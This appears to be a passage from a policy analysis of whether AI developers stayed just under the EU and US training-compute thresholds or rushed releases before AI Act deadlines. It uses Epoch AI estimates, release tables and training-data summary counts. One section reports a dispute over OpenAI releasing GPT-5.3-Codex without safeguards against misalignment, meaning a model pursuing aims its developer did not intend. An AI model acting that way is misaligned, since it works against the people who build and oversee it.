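Meta is unlikely to have limited the size of Llama 3 70B to avoid regulatory duties. It trained the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on the same 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model's compute follows from a conventional model size and the data Meta had. Three months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Shrinking one model to avoid duties would make little sense if the next model incurred them. The same applies to Movie Gen, a video model that Meta described in a research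 paper but did not release.

Qwen2.5-72B fits the pattern of threshold gaming better. None of Alibaba's models is among Epoch's 33, so by staying below the threshold the company would have avoided the full cost of crossing it for the first time. Alibaba also published the model's weights, and an open-source developer takes on more new duties at the threshold than a closed-model developer.

But the figure has an ordinary explanation, which is that Alibaba used more training data. It kept the model the same size as its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, and increased the data from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens, which raised compute from 3.0 × 10^24 to 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A model of this size would have crossed the threshold at about 23 trillion tokens. Evidence of gaming would have to show that Alibaba wanted to use at least that much data and stopped because of the rule.

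Common choices of model and dataset size can produce a cluster in training compute without any threshold gaming. Several developers have chosen model sizes of about 70 billion parameters, and 15 to 18 trillion tokens was a common amount of data for a large run in 2024. Training a model of that size on that much data takes 6 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. An excess of models in that range could therefore mostly reflect the popularity of one model size.

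Inflection-2 came out a few weeks before the December 2023 agreement, so its release isn't evidence of how a developer responds to a settled rule. Inflection gave the model's training compute as about 10^25 FLOP. The law applies only to models trained with more than that, so the rounded figure doesn't show whether Inflection-2 was covered.

The training compute of its successor, Inflection-2.5, is even less certain. Inflection said that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 beats Inflection-2 on many benchmarks, and so presumably used at least as much compute. That is reasonable, but developers often improve their models without using more compute. If the lower figure is right, Inflection went from the threshold to 16% below it just after legislators agreed on the rule,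 which looks like gaming, but the higher figure would mean that it stayed at the threshold.

Epoch's figure for Mistral Large comes from dividing a reported training cost by the rental price at Scaleway, a French cloud provider. If Mistral paid 15% more than that for its chips, the estimate falls to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, is more informative because Epoch puts it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. Mistral is a European company that later asked for the rules to be delayed, and a second-tier developer of the kind with the most to gain from staying below the threshold. It seems to have crossed anyway, though at a time when a new model would not face the duties for three years.

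The other models just above the threshold are weaker evidence about the European rule. Saudi Aramco built Metabrain for its own business. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra partly to show that its own Ascend chips could handle a model of that size. Both Huawei and Zhipu sell AI models mainly in China. A developer with no plans to sell in the EU has no reason to avoid 10^25 FLOP, so the count should arguably exclude these models. That would leave only Inflection's models and Mistral Large in the first band.

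### How often an estimate is on the wrong side

Epoch tested its benchmark method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2. The two test models closest to the threshold were both below it, but the method put both above it. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 70B, which used 6.3 × 10^24.

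One can work out how often this should happen. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. If the typical error is a factor of 2.2, the average absolute error is log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34, and the standard deviation is about 1.25 times that, or 0.43. For a model with true compute C, the chance that the estimate exceeds 10^25 is

P = 1 − Φ((25 − log₁₀ C) / 0.43)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, log₁₀ C is 24.954, so the threshold is only 0.11 standard deviations away.

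| True compute (FLOP) | Chance that the estimate is above 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 11% |
| 5 × 10^24 | 24% |
| 7 × 10^24 | 36% |
| 9 × 10^24 | 46% |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | 63% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 76% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 95% |

The method therefore has about a 46% chance of placing a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP above the threshold. If ten developers had all stopped there to avoid the rule, Epoch would on average place between four and five of them above the threshold and spread the rest over a wide range below it, so neither the cluster nor the gap would be visible. The seven test results suggest a slightly smaller standard deviation, about 0.36, but that lowers the 46% only to 45%.

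Epoch AI's method may also tend to overestimate compute. It overestimated all four test models whose true compute was between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so newer models tend to look as if they used more than they did. Epoch AI tried to correct for this by fitting its curves only to relatively efficient models.

This bias is worst for the models that matter most here, those deliberately kept just below the threshold. If a developer stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and makes up the lost capability through distillation or better post-training, the model will score like one trained with more compute, and the benchmark method will put it above the threshold. For the same reason, these estimates can't show whether models below the threshold are unusually capable for their compute. Epoch advises leaving the estimates out of any analysis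 of how benchmark scores relate to compute.

At least seven of the 25 figures come mainly from benchmarks, including those for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of the six figures in the first band does, so the count there is more reliable than the others. The other methods have errors too. In Epoch's database, even a "confident" record has a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction, so a model listed at 10^25 FLOP could have used from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. The interval widens to a factor of ten for a "likely" record and 31 for a "speculative" one. The factor of three seems too pessimistic for a model with published parameter and token counts, since the formula is usually much more accurate than that.

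### Grok 3 and the American threshold

The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data came out suspiciously soon after the US reporting rule for such models ended. Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report models above this threshold, was in force from October 2023 until its revocation on 20 January 2025. Epoch had earlier projected that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year, but no model released that year is known to have done so. xAI released Grok 3, trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, four weeks after the revocation.

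The training dates rule out the repeal of Executive Order 14110 as the reason for Grok 3's scale. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 H100 chips, came online over Labor Day weekend in 2024. Musk said the cluster took 122 days to build, so work began around May, six months before the presidential election. According to Teslarati, xAI finished pre-training Grok 3 in early January 2025, while the order was still in force.

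At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. In the four months between September and early January, they could have performed about 4.3 × 10^26, close to Epoch's estimate. Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes Musk as putting the model's compute at ten times that of Grok 2, which would be 3 × 10^26 FLOP based on Epoch's estimate of 3.0 × 10^25 for Grok 2. On either figure, xAI crossed the threshold before the end of 2024. Delaying the release would not have avoided the order's reporting duty, which began when a company planned such a model.

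A shortage of chips better explains why no model released that year reached 10^26 FLOP. Reaching that total in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s working together. Meta used about 16,000 for Llama 3.1 405B, and a 10^26 FLOP run on that many would have taken six months. Clusters large enough to do it comfortably were only being completed during 2024.

OpenAI probably crossed the American threshold at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in late February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the rated speed, that gives 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, all above the threshold. Even the shortest of these runs must have started by late November 2024, while the executive order was in force. However, Epoch's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 below the threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its benchmark scores.

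The highest training compute on Epoch's list for models announced in 2024 is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That is about 40% of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If developers had been avoiding the threshold, there should have been models just under it, since they had no reason to stop so far below. The incentive to avoid it was also small, because the order required only reports, and avoiding them would have been worthwhile only for runs slightly above the threshold.

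None of this tests the state laws that now use the same threshold. California's took effect in January 2026, and the only model on Epoch's list with estimated training compute near but above 10^26 FLOP, Claude Opus 4, was released in May 2025. Epoch estimates that it used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

### Two models that stayed smaller

In February 2025, the newsletter One Useful Thing described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as part of a new generation of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold. Anthropic then told the writer that the model was under the threshold, and the writer added a note saying that it "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

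Anthropic's correction shows little sign of gaming, although its wording sounds legalistic. At about $14 million per 10^25 FLOP, a run costing $30 million to $50 million uses between 2.1 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates 3.4 × 10^25. A developer trying to stay just under the threshold could have used almost three times as much. The American reporting duty had also ended a month earlier, and Anthropic added that its future models would be much bigger. The correction does show that even an informed user can tell little about a model's compute from using it.

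OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation. The drop makes GPT-5 look like a stronger candidate for threshold gaming, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes it to post-training. Epoch estimates that new reasoning techniques could give a developer the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, OpenAI could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training.

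According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have needed more experiments, post-training data and time. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch also mentions the lower cost of running a smaller model, but is unsure how much that mattered.

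Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Continuing the old trend with a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up about half of them for three months, and OpenAI needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

Epoch does not list regulation among its reasons. This is only weak evidence that regulation played no part, since Epoch was working from outside OpenAI, which has not confirmed its account. But the legal explanation also has problems. If GPT-5 used roughly as much compute as Epoch's illustration implies, about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, it was still above the European threshold. It may have been well below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but no American law required developers to report or publish anything at that level when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. A large developer can therefore drop below a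 threshold for commercial reasons alone, and a researcher looking only at the compute figures could mistake this for gaming.

The change also began earlier and went beyond OpenAI. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that the leading models of late 2024 were about a tenth of the size of GPT-4, which had around 1.8 trillion parameters. Training compute did not fall with size, because developers trained these smaller models on more data. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. For most of that time, the leading models were comfortably above the European threshold and below the American one, a range that neither rule gives developers a reason to choose.

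### What developers no longer publish

Each of Epoch's methods needs information from developers, and leading developers now publish much less of it. Stanford HAI (2026) reports in its annual AI Index that frontier developers have stopped disclosing parameter counts, but that outsiders can still estimate training compute independently. This is true of the overall trend, but without parameter counts Epoch can't use its most accurate method, and its other methods are too rough to show which side of a threshold a nearby model falls on.

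The hardware method depends on what companies disclose. *Grok 3 Scales Up* noted at the time that xAI had released Grok 3 without disclosing its parameter count, training data or methods. For its successor, Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours, which at 30% to 50% of the rated speed is 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. It warns that the estimate rests largely on public statements from xAI that "are often vague". Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives the figure as about 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 is far above both thresholds on either figure, but a similar discrepancy could change whether a model near a threshold is counted as crossing it.

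Benchmark scores remain public, but Epoch does not use the benchmark method for reasoning models, which now include nearly all leading models, so the data have become sparse. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, although it estimated that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached around 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth slowed sharply or, more likely, developers have trained larger models without publishing enough information for anyone to estimate their training compute.

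The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI used their listing documents to work out what they spent on computing for research and development. No single training run could have cost more than this total, so it can show that a company could not have afforded to cross a threshold. If a company could have afforded to, the total does not show whether it chose to stay below.

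Open-weight models are the main exception, because anyone who downloads one can count its parameters, and their developers often publish the number of training tokens too. A future bunching test would therefore rely heavily on these models. Their developers face a larger jump in duties at 10^25 FLOP than others do, so a test on them alone could overstate how strongly the whole industry responds.

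A developer may withhold its compute figures because rivals could learn from them how it built the model, so silence isn't proof of threshold gaming. Without the figures, though, outsiders can't show that a developer deliberately trained to just under the threshold, and they can't easily clear one that came in under it for ordinary reasons. Providers of closed general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources used in training, and the European Commission can request it even for models below 10^25 FLOP. With those records, the Commission could count models on both sides of the threshold without relying on benchmark scores.

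## Releases and compliance filings around the deadlines

Release dates are public, so pre-deadline acceleration should be easier to detect than threshold gaming. Developers that released a new model in the EU before 2 August 2025 gained up to two years to comply, but the main releases of that summer show no sign of a rush. Several large developers released models on their own schedule and published the required training summaries months late, around the time the European Commission gained the power to fine them.

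### The claim of a rush

VasuGPT's *Why Is OpenAI Rushing GPT-5?*, a newsletter issue of 1 August 2025, claimed that Google and OpenAI were "desperate to release everything they can" before the deadline and predicted that GPT-5 would arrive within a couple of days. The author understood the transition period for older models, but inferred the motive from a busy summer and cited nothing from either company. The newsletter also exaggerated the stakes by saying that OpenAI would have to publish details of its model's architecture, which the Act does not require.

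No developer seems to have said publicly that it brought a release forward because of the date. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the cutoff. It would have had to launch by 1 August to qualify for the transition period. Under the illustrative costs used earlier for a developer with a successor due in six months, launching six days earlier would have cost about $72,000 and saved about $0.9 million. Either OpenAI's real costs were very different, for example because the model was not ready, or the company did not value the transition period much.

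OpenAI knew about the 2 August 2025 date in advance. *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, which it published in 2024, told customers that existing general-purpose systems would have until August 2027 to comply. In an update of 11 July 2025, the company announced that it would sign the code of practice and explained how it was preparing for 2 August.

GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, is better evidence because its planned release date was public. On 11 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had intended to release the model the following week but needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI released it on 5 August. The delay moved the release from July to August, the opposite of what a developer would do to beat the deadline. Safety testing evidently mattered more to OpenAI than the deadline, though the company may still have considered it.

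### Major releases from June to September 2025

The table lists nine developers' main general-purpose language models by the date the developer announced each release. It leaves out image, video and coding models, very small models and minor updates. The last column is a judgement based on the models' names and the developers' descriptions.

| Date | Model | Developer | New model or upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
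| 10 June | o3-pro | OpenAI | Upgrade |
| 10 June | Magistral | Mistral | Upgrade |
| 17 June | Gemini 2.5 Pro, general release | Google | Previewed in March |
| 9 July | Grok 4 | xAI | New |
| 11 July | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | New |
| 21 July | Qwen3-235B, July version | Alibaba | Upgrade |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | New |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google | Upgrade |
| **2 August** | **Duties begin** | | |
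| 5 August | GPT-OSS | OpenAI | New |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Upgrade |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI | New |
| 12 August | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Mistral | Upgrade |
| 21 August | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | Upgrade |
| 5 September | Kimi K2, September version | Moonshot AI | Upgrade |
| 5 September | Qwen3-Max, preview | Alibaba | New |
| 11 September | Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | New |
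| 19 September | Grok 4 Fast | xAI | Unclear |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Unclear |
| 29 September | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | Upgrade |
| 30 September | GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | Upgrade |

Five models came out in the 30 days before 2 August and five in the 30 days starting on that date. In 21-day windows, which fit the predicted pattern better, three came out before and five after.

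Google may have gained nothing by releasing Deep Think the day before the duties began, though the timing makes it look like the clearest case of beating the deadline. Google had offered Gemini 2.5 since the spring, and under the Commission's guidelines a later version keeps the original model's 2027 compliance date. If Deep Think was such a version, Google could have released it a week later and kept the same date. Only new models gained from an early release. Three came out before the deadline and two after, a difference too small to be much evidence of acceleration.

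Two of the three new models in July, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, came from Chinese companies that compete mainly with one another. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 on the last day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and the conference seems to explain the timing at least as well as the European law does.

Release counts across the same summer give no more support for a rush. The four consecutive 30-day windows starting on 3 June had three, five, five and seven releases. If developers had moved releases from August to July, the count should have dropped after 2 August, but it held steady and then rose.

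The same weeks in earlier years are also a useful comparison, because companies may normally avoid August releases. The next table shows the number of releases by six developers with large Western markets: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI.

| Year | 3 July to 1 August | 2 to 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 (Claude 2, Llama 2) | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large 2) | 1 (Grok-2) |
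| 2025 | 2 (Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | 4 (GPT-OSS, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Mistral Medium 3.1) |

Releases were more concentrated before 2 August in 2023 and 2024, when there was no deadline, than in 2025, when there was one. In 2023 and 2024 together, these developers released five models before that date and one in the rest of the month. In 2025, they released twice as many after the date as before it. These counts depend on which models one considers major, but adding a model or two to either side would not make 2025 a clear case of pre-deadline acceleration.

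### What the test could miss

A test with so few releases can easily miss a real effect. Suppose developers normally release four major models a month, independently of one another, so that the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. At that rate, a month has a 5.1% chance of eight or more releases, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would need at least nine in the month before a deadline to show a significant increase.

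If the deadline really doubled the rate to eight a month, the chance of seeing nine or more releases would be

P(X ≥ 9 | mean 8) ≈ 0.41

The test would therefore miss a true doubling more than half the time. The table shows how the chance of detection rises with the normal rate.

| Normal releases a month | Releases needed to pass | Chance of detecting a true doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 41% |
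| 5 | 10 | 54% |
| 12 | 19 | 87% |

The list for summer 2025 averages five releases a month. A researcher could raise that to twelve by including small models and minor updates, but developers gain little from releasing most of these before a deadline, so the larger sample might only dilute the effect.

Comparing the windows before and after the date has the same problem. With ten releases, at least nine would have to fall before 2 August for the test to detect a shift. If developers had brought forward half the releases they would otherwise have made in August, each of the ten would have had a 75% chance of falling before the date, and the test would have detected the shift only 24% of the time.

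The even split is still evidence against a shift that large, which would leave five or fewer releases before the date only about 8% of the time. If developers had moved a quarter of the August releases, that result would occur about 31% of the time. A general rush is therefore unlikely, but one or two developers could have hurried without noticeably changing the counts.

These calculations also assume that developers choose release dates independently, which is not the case. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 5 August, and companies often time launches to respond to a rival or draw attention away from one. Such clustering makes very busy and very quiet months more common than they would be under a Poisson distribution, so a researcher who ignored it would too often find deadline effects that are not real.

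### The later dates

The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but no developer's duties changed, so theory predicts that developers would not speed up releases beforehand. Launch dates from that summer would be a poor test of this prediction because safety pauses also delay releases by weeks or months. OpenAI, for example, paused a model over cybersecurity concerns in August (Wright 2026, *AI Round-Up*). A researcher looking only at launch dates could mistake the resulting gap for a reaction to the law.

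California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI released two major general-purpose models between 2 and 31 December 2025 (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) and none in the first 30 days of January. A year earlier, with no such law, the same companies released three in December (the full version of o1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and none in the first 30 days of January. Companies like to launch products before the holidays and have little ready just after them, which would produce this pattern even without a legal deadline.

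New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a rush to release models before it would also be hard to distinguish from the usual seasonal pattern. In both previous winters, American developers released several models in December and few in January. A developer moving an announced January launch to December would be better evidence that the deadline affected timing.

### Training summaries came with enforcement

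What developers did to comply is more revealing than when they released their models. Outsiders can't see the technical documentation that providers keep for the authorities, but they can check whether a provider has published its summary of training content. The European Commission wants these summaries to help copyright holders learn what kinds of material went into a model and whether the provider respected the conditions for mining it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2025), a summary is due by the time the provider places the model on the EU market.

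Few large developers met that deadline in the first year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece published on 9 December by a European policy organisation, found no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's new models. All three companies had signed the code of practice, and each had published only a sentence or a short paragraph on its training data. OpenAI's sentence for GPT-5 gave its broad sources as the public internet, partner companies, and users or human trainers.

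*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) still found no training data summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. It assessed five summaries, mostly from open-source projects, and four passed. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research effort, produced the best one, for its Apertus model. Since small teams completed these summaries, it is hard to believe that companies with thousands of employees were unable to.

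The number of training-data summaries rose quickly as enforcement approached. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, counted summaries for eleven models shortly before August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, assessed 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, published on 7 August 2026. By early December, the count on the group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80.

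| When | Who counted | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Open Future | None for the three model families examined | GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 families |
| March 2026 | Blankvoort and colleagues | Five assessed, none from OpenAI, Google or xAI | No count |
| Summer 2026, before enforcement | Maynard | 11 models | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 39 | 20 |
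| Early December 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 80 | 46 |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because some of the growth comes from more thorough searching. The AI Accountability Lab complained that the documents were very hard to find, and that OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page instead of with each model's documentation. But dates in the documents also suggest that enforcement was the trigger. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists 11 December 2025 as the date the company placed the model on the EU market and 30 July 2026 as the date of the last update. The update came 231 days after release and three days before the Commission could impose fines.

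OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the dates for that model as 23 April and 29 July 2026. Maynard had already counted this summary, so OpenAI may have published it before its last update. An early version of OpenAI's help page on the Act did not mention training summaries, but the Chinese version, *欧盟 AI 法案*, did by late June. OpenAI therefore seems to have begun publishing summaries in the last months before enforcement, well after both models were on sale.

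OpenAI's training-content summary for its next flagship model was on time. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the company began releasing the model.

Chinese developers published later, and in August the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Wright reports. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) adds that the requests covered copyright as well as security. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. By December, the lab had also found summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.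 The timing suggests that the requests helped prompt these summaries, though the companies may have been preparing them anyway. A request does not imply a breach.

Many of the published summaries lack detail. In August, most scored a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness, and no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. The lab gave the GPT-5.5 summary 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness, mainly because OpenAI described its data in general terms (AI Accountability Lab). These scores reflect the lab's own standards, and Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), who developed the grading method, point out that the AI Office has not explained how to judge whether a summary is detailed enough. A provider can therefore file on time and disclose little without clearly breaking the rule.

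### GPT-5 and the transition period

GPT-5 may be the most interesting gap in the record. Within weeks of its release, Uuk reported concerns in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* about whether OpenAI had complied with the Act, particularly on training data. In December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab did not list GPT-5 among the models with a summary or those missing one, though it judged that summaries were missing for GPT-OSS and Claude Opus 4.1, both released two days before GPT-5.

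OpenAI has not clearly said how it classifies GPT-5. It describes GPT-5.2 as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and says the GPT-5.2 summary covers that model and later releases in the same lifecycle, which excludes GPT-5, released four months earlier. If GPT-5 was a new model, its summary was due on 7 August 2025. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on the pre-training run of a model already on sale in Europe, it could argue under the Commission's guidelines that the summary is not due until August 2027.

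That argument would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier reading of the law. In its 2024 primer, the company limited the extra time to systems "that have not been subject to a substantial modification", a description that is unlikely to fit a new flagship model. But the Commission's later guidelines are more lenient toward original developers, and outsiders don't know whether GPT-5 had its own pre-training run. A model's number doesn't reliably indicate whether it did, as GPT-5.2 shows.

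Anthropic's record is similarly ambiguous. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the company has published summaries for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and several later models, but not for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic may consider these six to be later versions of models it sold before August 2025. Or it may have started filing in spring 2026 and not yet gone back to the older models.

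Maynard attributes most missing summaries to the transition period and expects them to appear by August 2027. This can't be the whole explanation, because he also counts Anthropic's Fable 5, a 2026 model whose summary was due on release unless it was a version of a model from before August 2025. The AI Accountability Lab counted 20 missing summaries in August, after excluding models whose summaries weren't due until 2027. Some of those 20 may not be breaches, because the Lab has to guess which models share a lifecycle. It noted, for instance, that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that this could be lawful if Luna is Sol's base model.

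At least one company, Microsoft, has not used all the extra time available to it. It has published summaries for three small models from 2023 (Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Phi-2) more than half a year before any of the summaries could be due.

### Refusing the code and staying out of the EU

TechRepublic reported in August 2025 that Meta had publicly refused to sign the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed to the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

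Companies may refuse to sign the voluntary code, but they must still comply with the Act. Signing did not reliably predict which companies would file on time. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed but still had no proper summaries in December 2025. Meta, which did not sign, had published one for its Muse Spark model by the time Maynard did his count, but he could still find none from Mistral.

Some companies have kept products out of Europe or launched them there late. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which could process images and text, from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Its main concern was how privacy law applied to training on Europeans' data. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora outside the EU in December 2024 and added EU countries about two months later. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had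 not yet begun in either case, so these cases are only weak evidence that companies were responding to those duties.

Howley, a commentator, told TechRepublic that some companies were already delaying EU launches or limiting access because the path to compliance was unclear and mistakes would be expensive, but the article gives no examples at that point. OpenAI's main models do not fit this description, since GPT-5.2 launched in the EU on the same day as its general release.

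Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview everywhere because it was concerned about the model's hacking ability, though the model is sometimes mentioned in connection with the deadlines. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that only selected technology and cybersecurity companies could use the model, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it while EU regulators had no access. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times, whereas OpenAI had volunteered access to its own cybersecurity model. Anthropic later published a European training summary for Mythos Preview, so it apparently accepted that even this limited release had placed the model on the EU market.

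### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The first prominent allegation under the law concerned OpenAI's own safety commitments. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. As a precaution, it treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework.

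The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The group interpreted the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the latter. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

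The allegation came from a campaign group and is not a finding by the state. The dispute is over how to read a sentence that OpenAI wrote. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but a developer that can clarify an ambiguous commitment after a release has considerable freedom to decide what the law requires of it.

The release also does not fit the pattern of pre-deadline acceleration. OpenAI would have had to release the model by 31 December, 36 days earlier, to avoid the report the law requires on it. Under the illustrative cost function used for earlier releases, that would have cost about $2.6 million, more than the $1 million maximum penalty for a single violation. A two-week delay to add safeguards would have cost $10 million, at the $5 million in weekly sales assumed earlier. A company that considered only the fine would have had little reason to hurry or to wait, although a public finding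 that it had broken its own safety rules might hurt it much more.

### Why filing late was cheaper than rushing

During the first year of the European duties, a developer could release a model on its preferred date and publish the summary later without risking an immediate fine. For a developer that planned to launch on 1 September 2025 and release a successor six months later, launching 31 days early would have cost about $1.9 million under the earlier assumptions and saved about $0.9 million. Launching as planned and publishing the summary in July 2026 would have cost almost nothing, provided the Commission did not later punish breaches the developer had already corrected.

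This may be why summaries cluster around the enforcement date while releases do not cluster before the compliance date. Filing late was still a breach where a summary was due. It is also less useful for avoiding the rules than accelerating a release, because it delays one document by at most a year and leaves the other duties in place.

OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are each seven pages long and use nearly the same wording. They differ mainly in the dates, the amount of video and the models that generated synthetic data. Having written one, the company could produce another in very little time, so preparing the summary can hardly have been the main expense.

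Reluctance to disclose training data better explains the delay. Open Future suggests that developers were waiting for someone else to publish the first full summary. The first company to list its sources would give copyright holders something to use in court, while its rivals could see what happened before publishing their own. Open Future also suspects that the companies did not want to show how similar their training data were. Blankvoort and colleagues likewise presume that the companies took advantage of the year without enforcement. Both groups campaign for more openness about training data, and neither cites an internal document, but the timing of the later filings supports their explanation.

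The developers have explained little. Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement*, a French news report from early 2026, says that companies blamed technical complexity and their inability to trace every source. This account is second-hand, and the report doesn't attribute it to any named company. The explanation is somewhat convincing for a full inventory of data collected over many years, but less so for the short document that the template requires, since OpenAI eventually completed it for GPT-5.2 using broad categories. OpenAI's current help page, *EU AI Act*, says that the company publishes summaries in accordance with its obligations, but does not explain the delay.

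Since August 2026, companies that don't file have risked a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, and Financial Express reports that the AI Office has added 38 staff. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, a 1% chance of a fine at a tenth of the maximum has an expected cost of €0.6 million, far more than the cost of filling in a seven-page form. Yet the AI Accountability Lab judged 46 summaries missing in December, including several for Google models released in 2026. Some of those models may share a summary with a related model. The other providers may think a fine is unlikely or value secrecy more than the money.

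## Responses to thresholds and deadlines in chip exports and other industries

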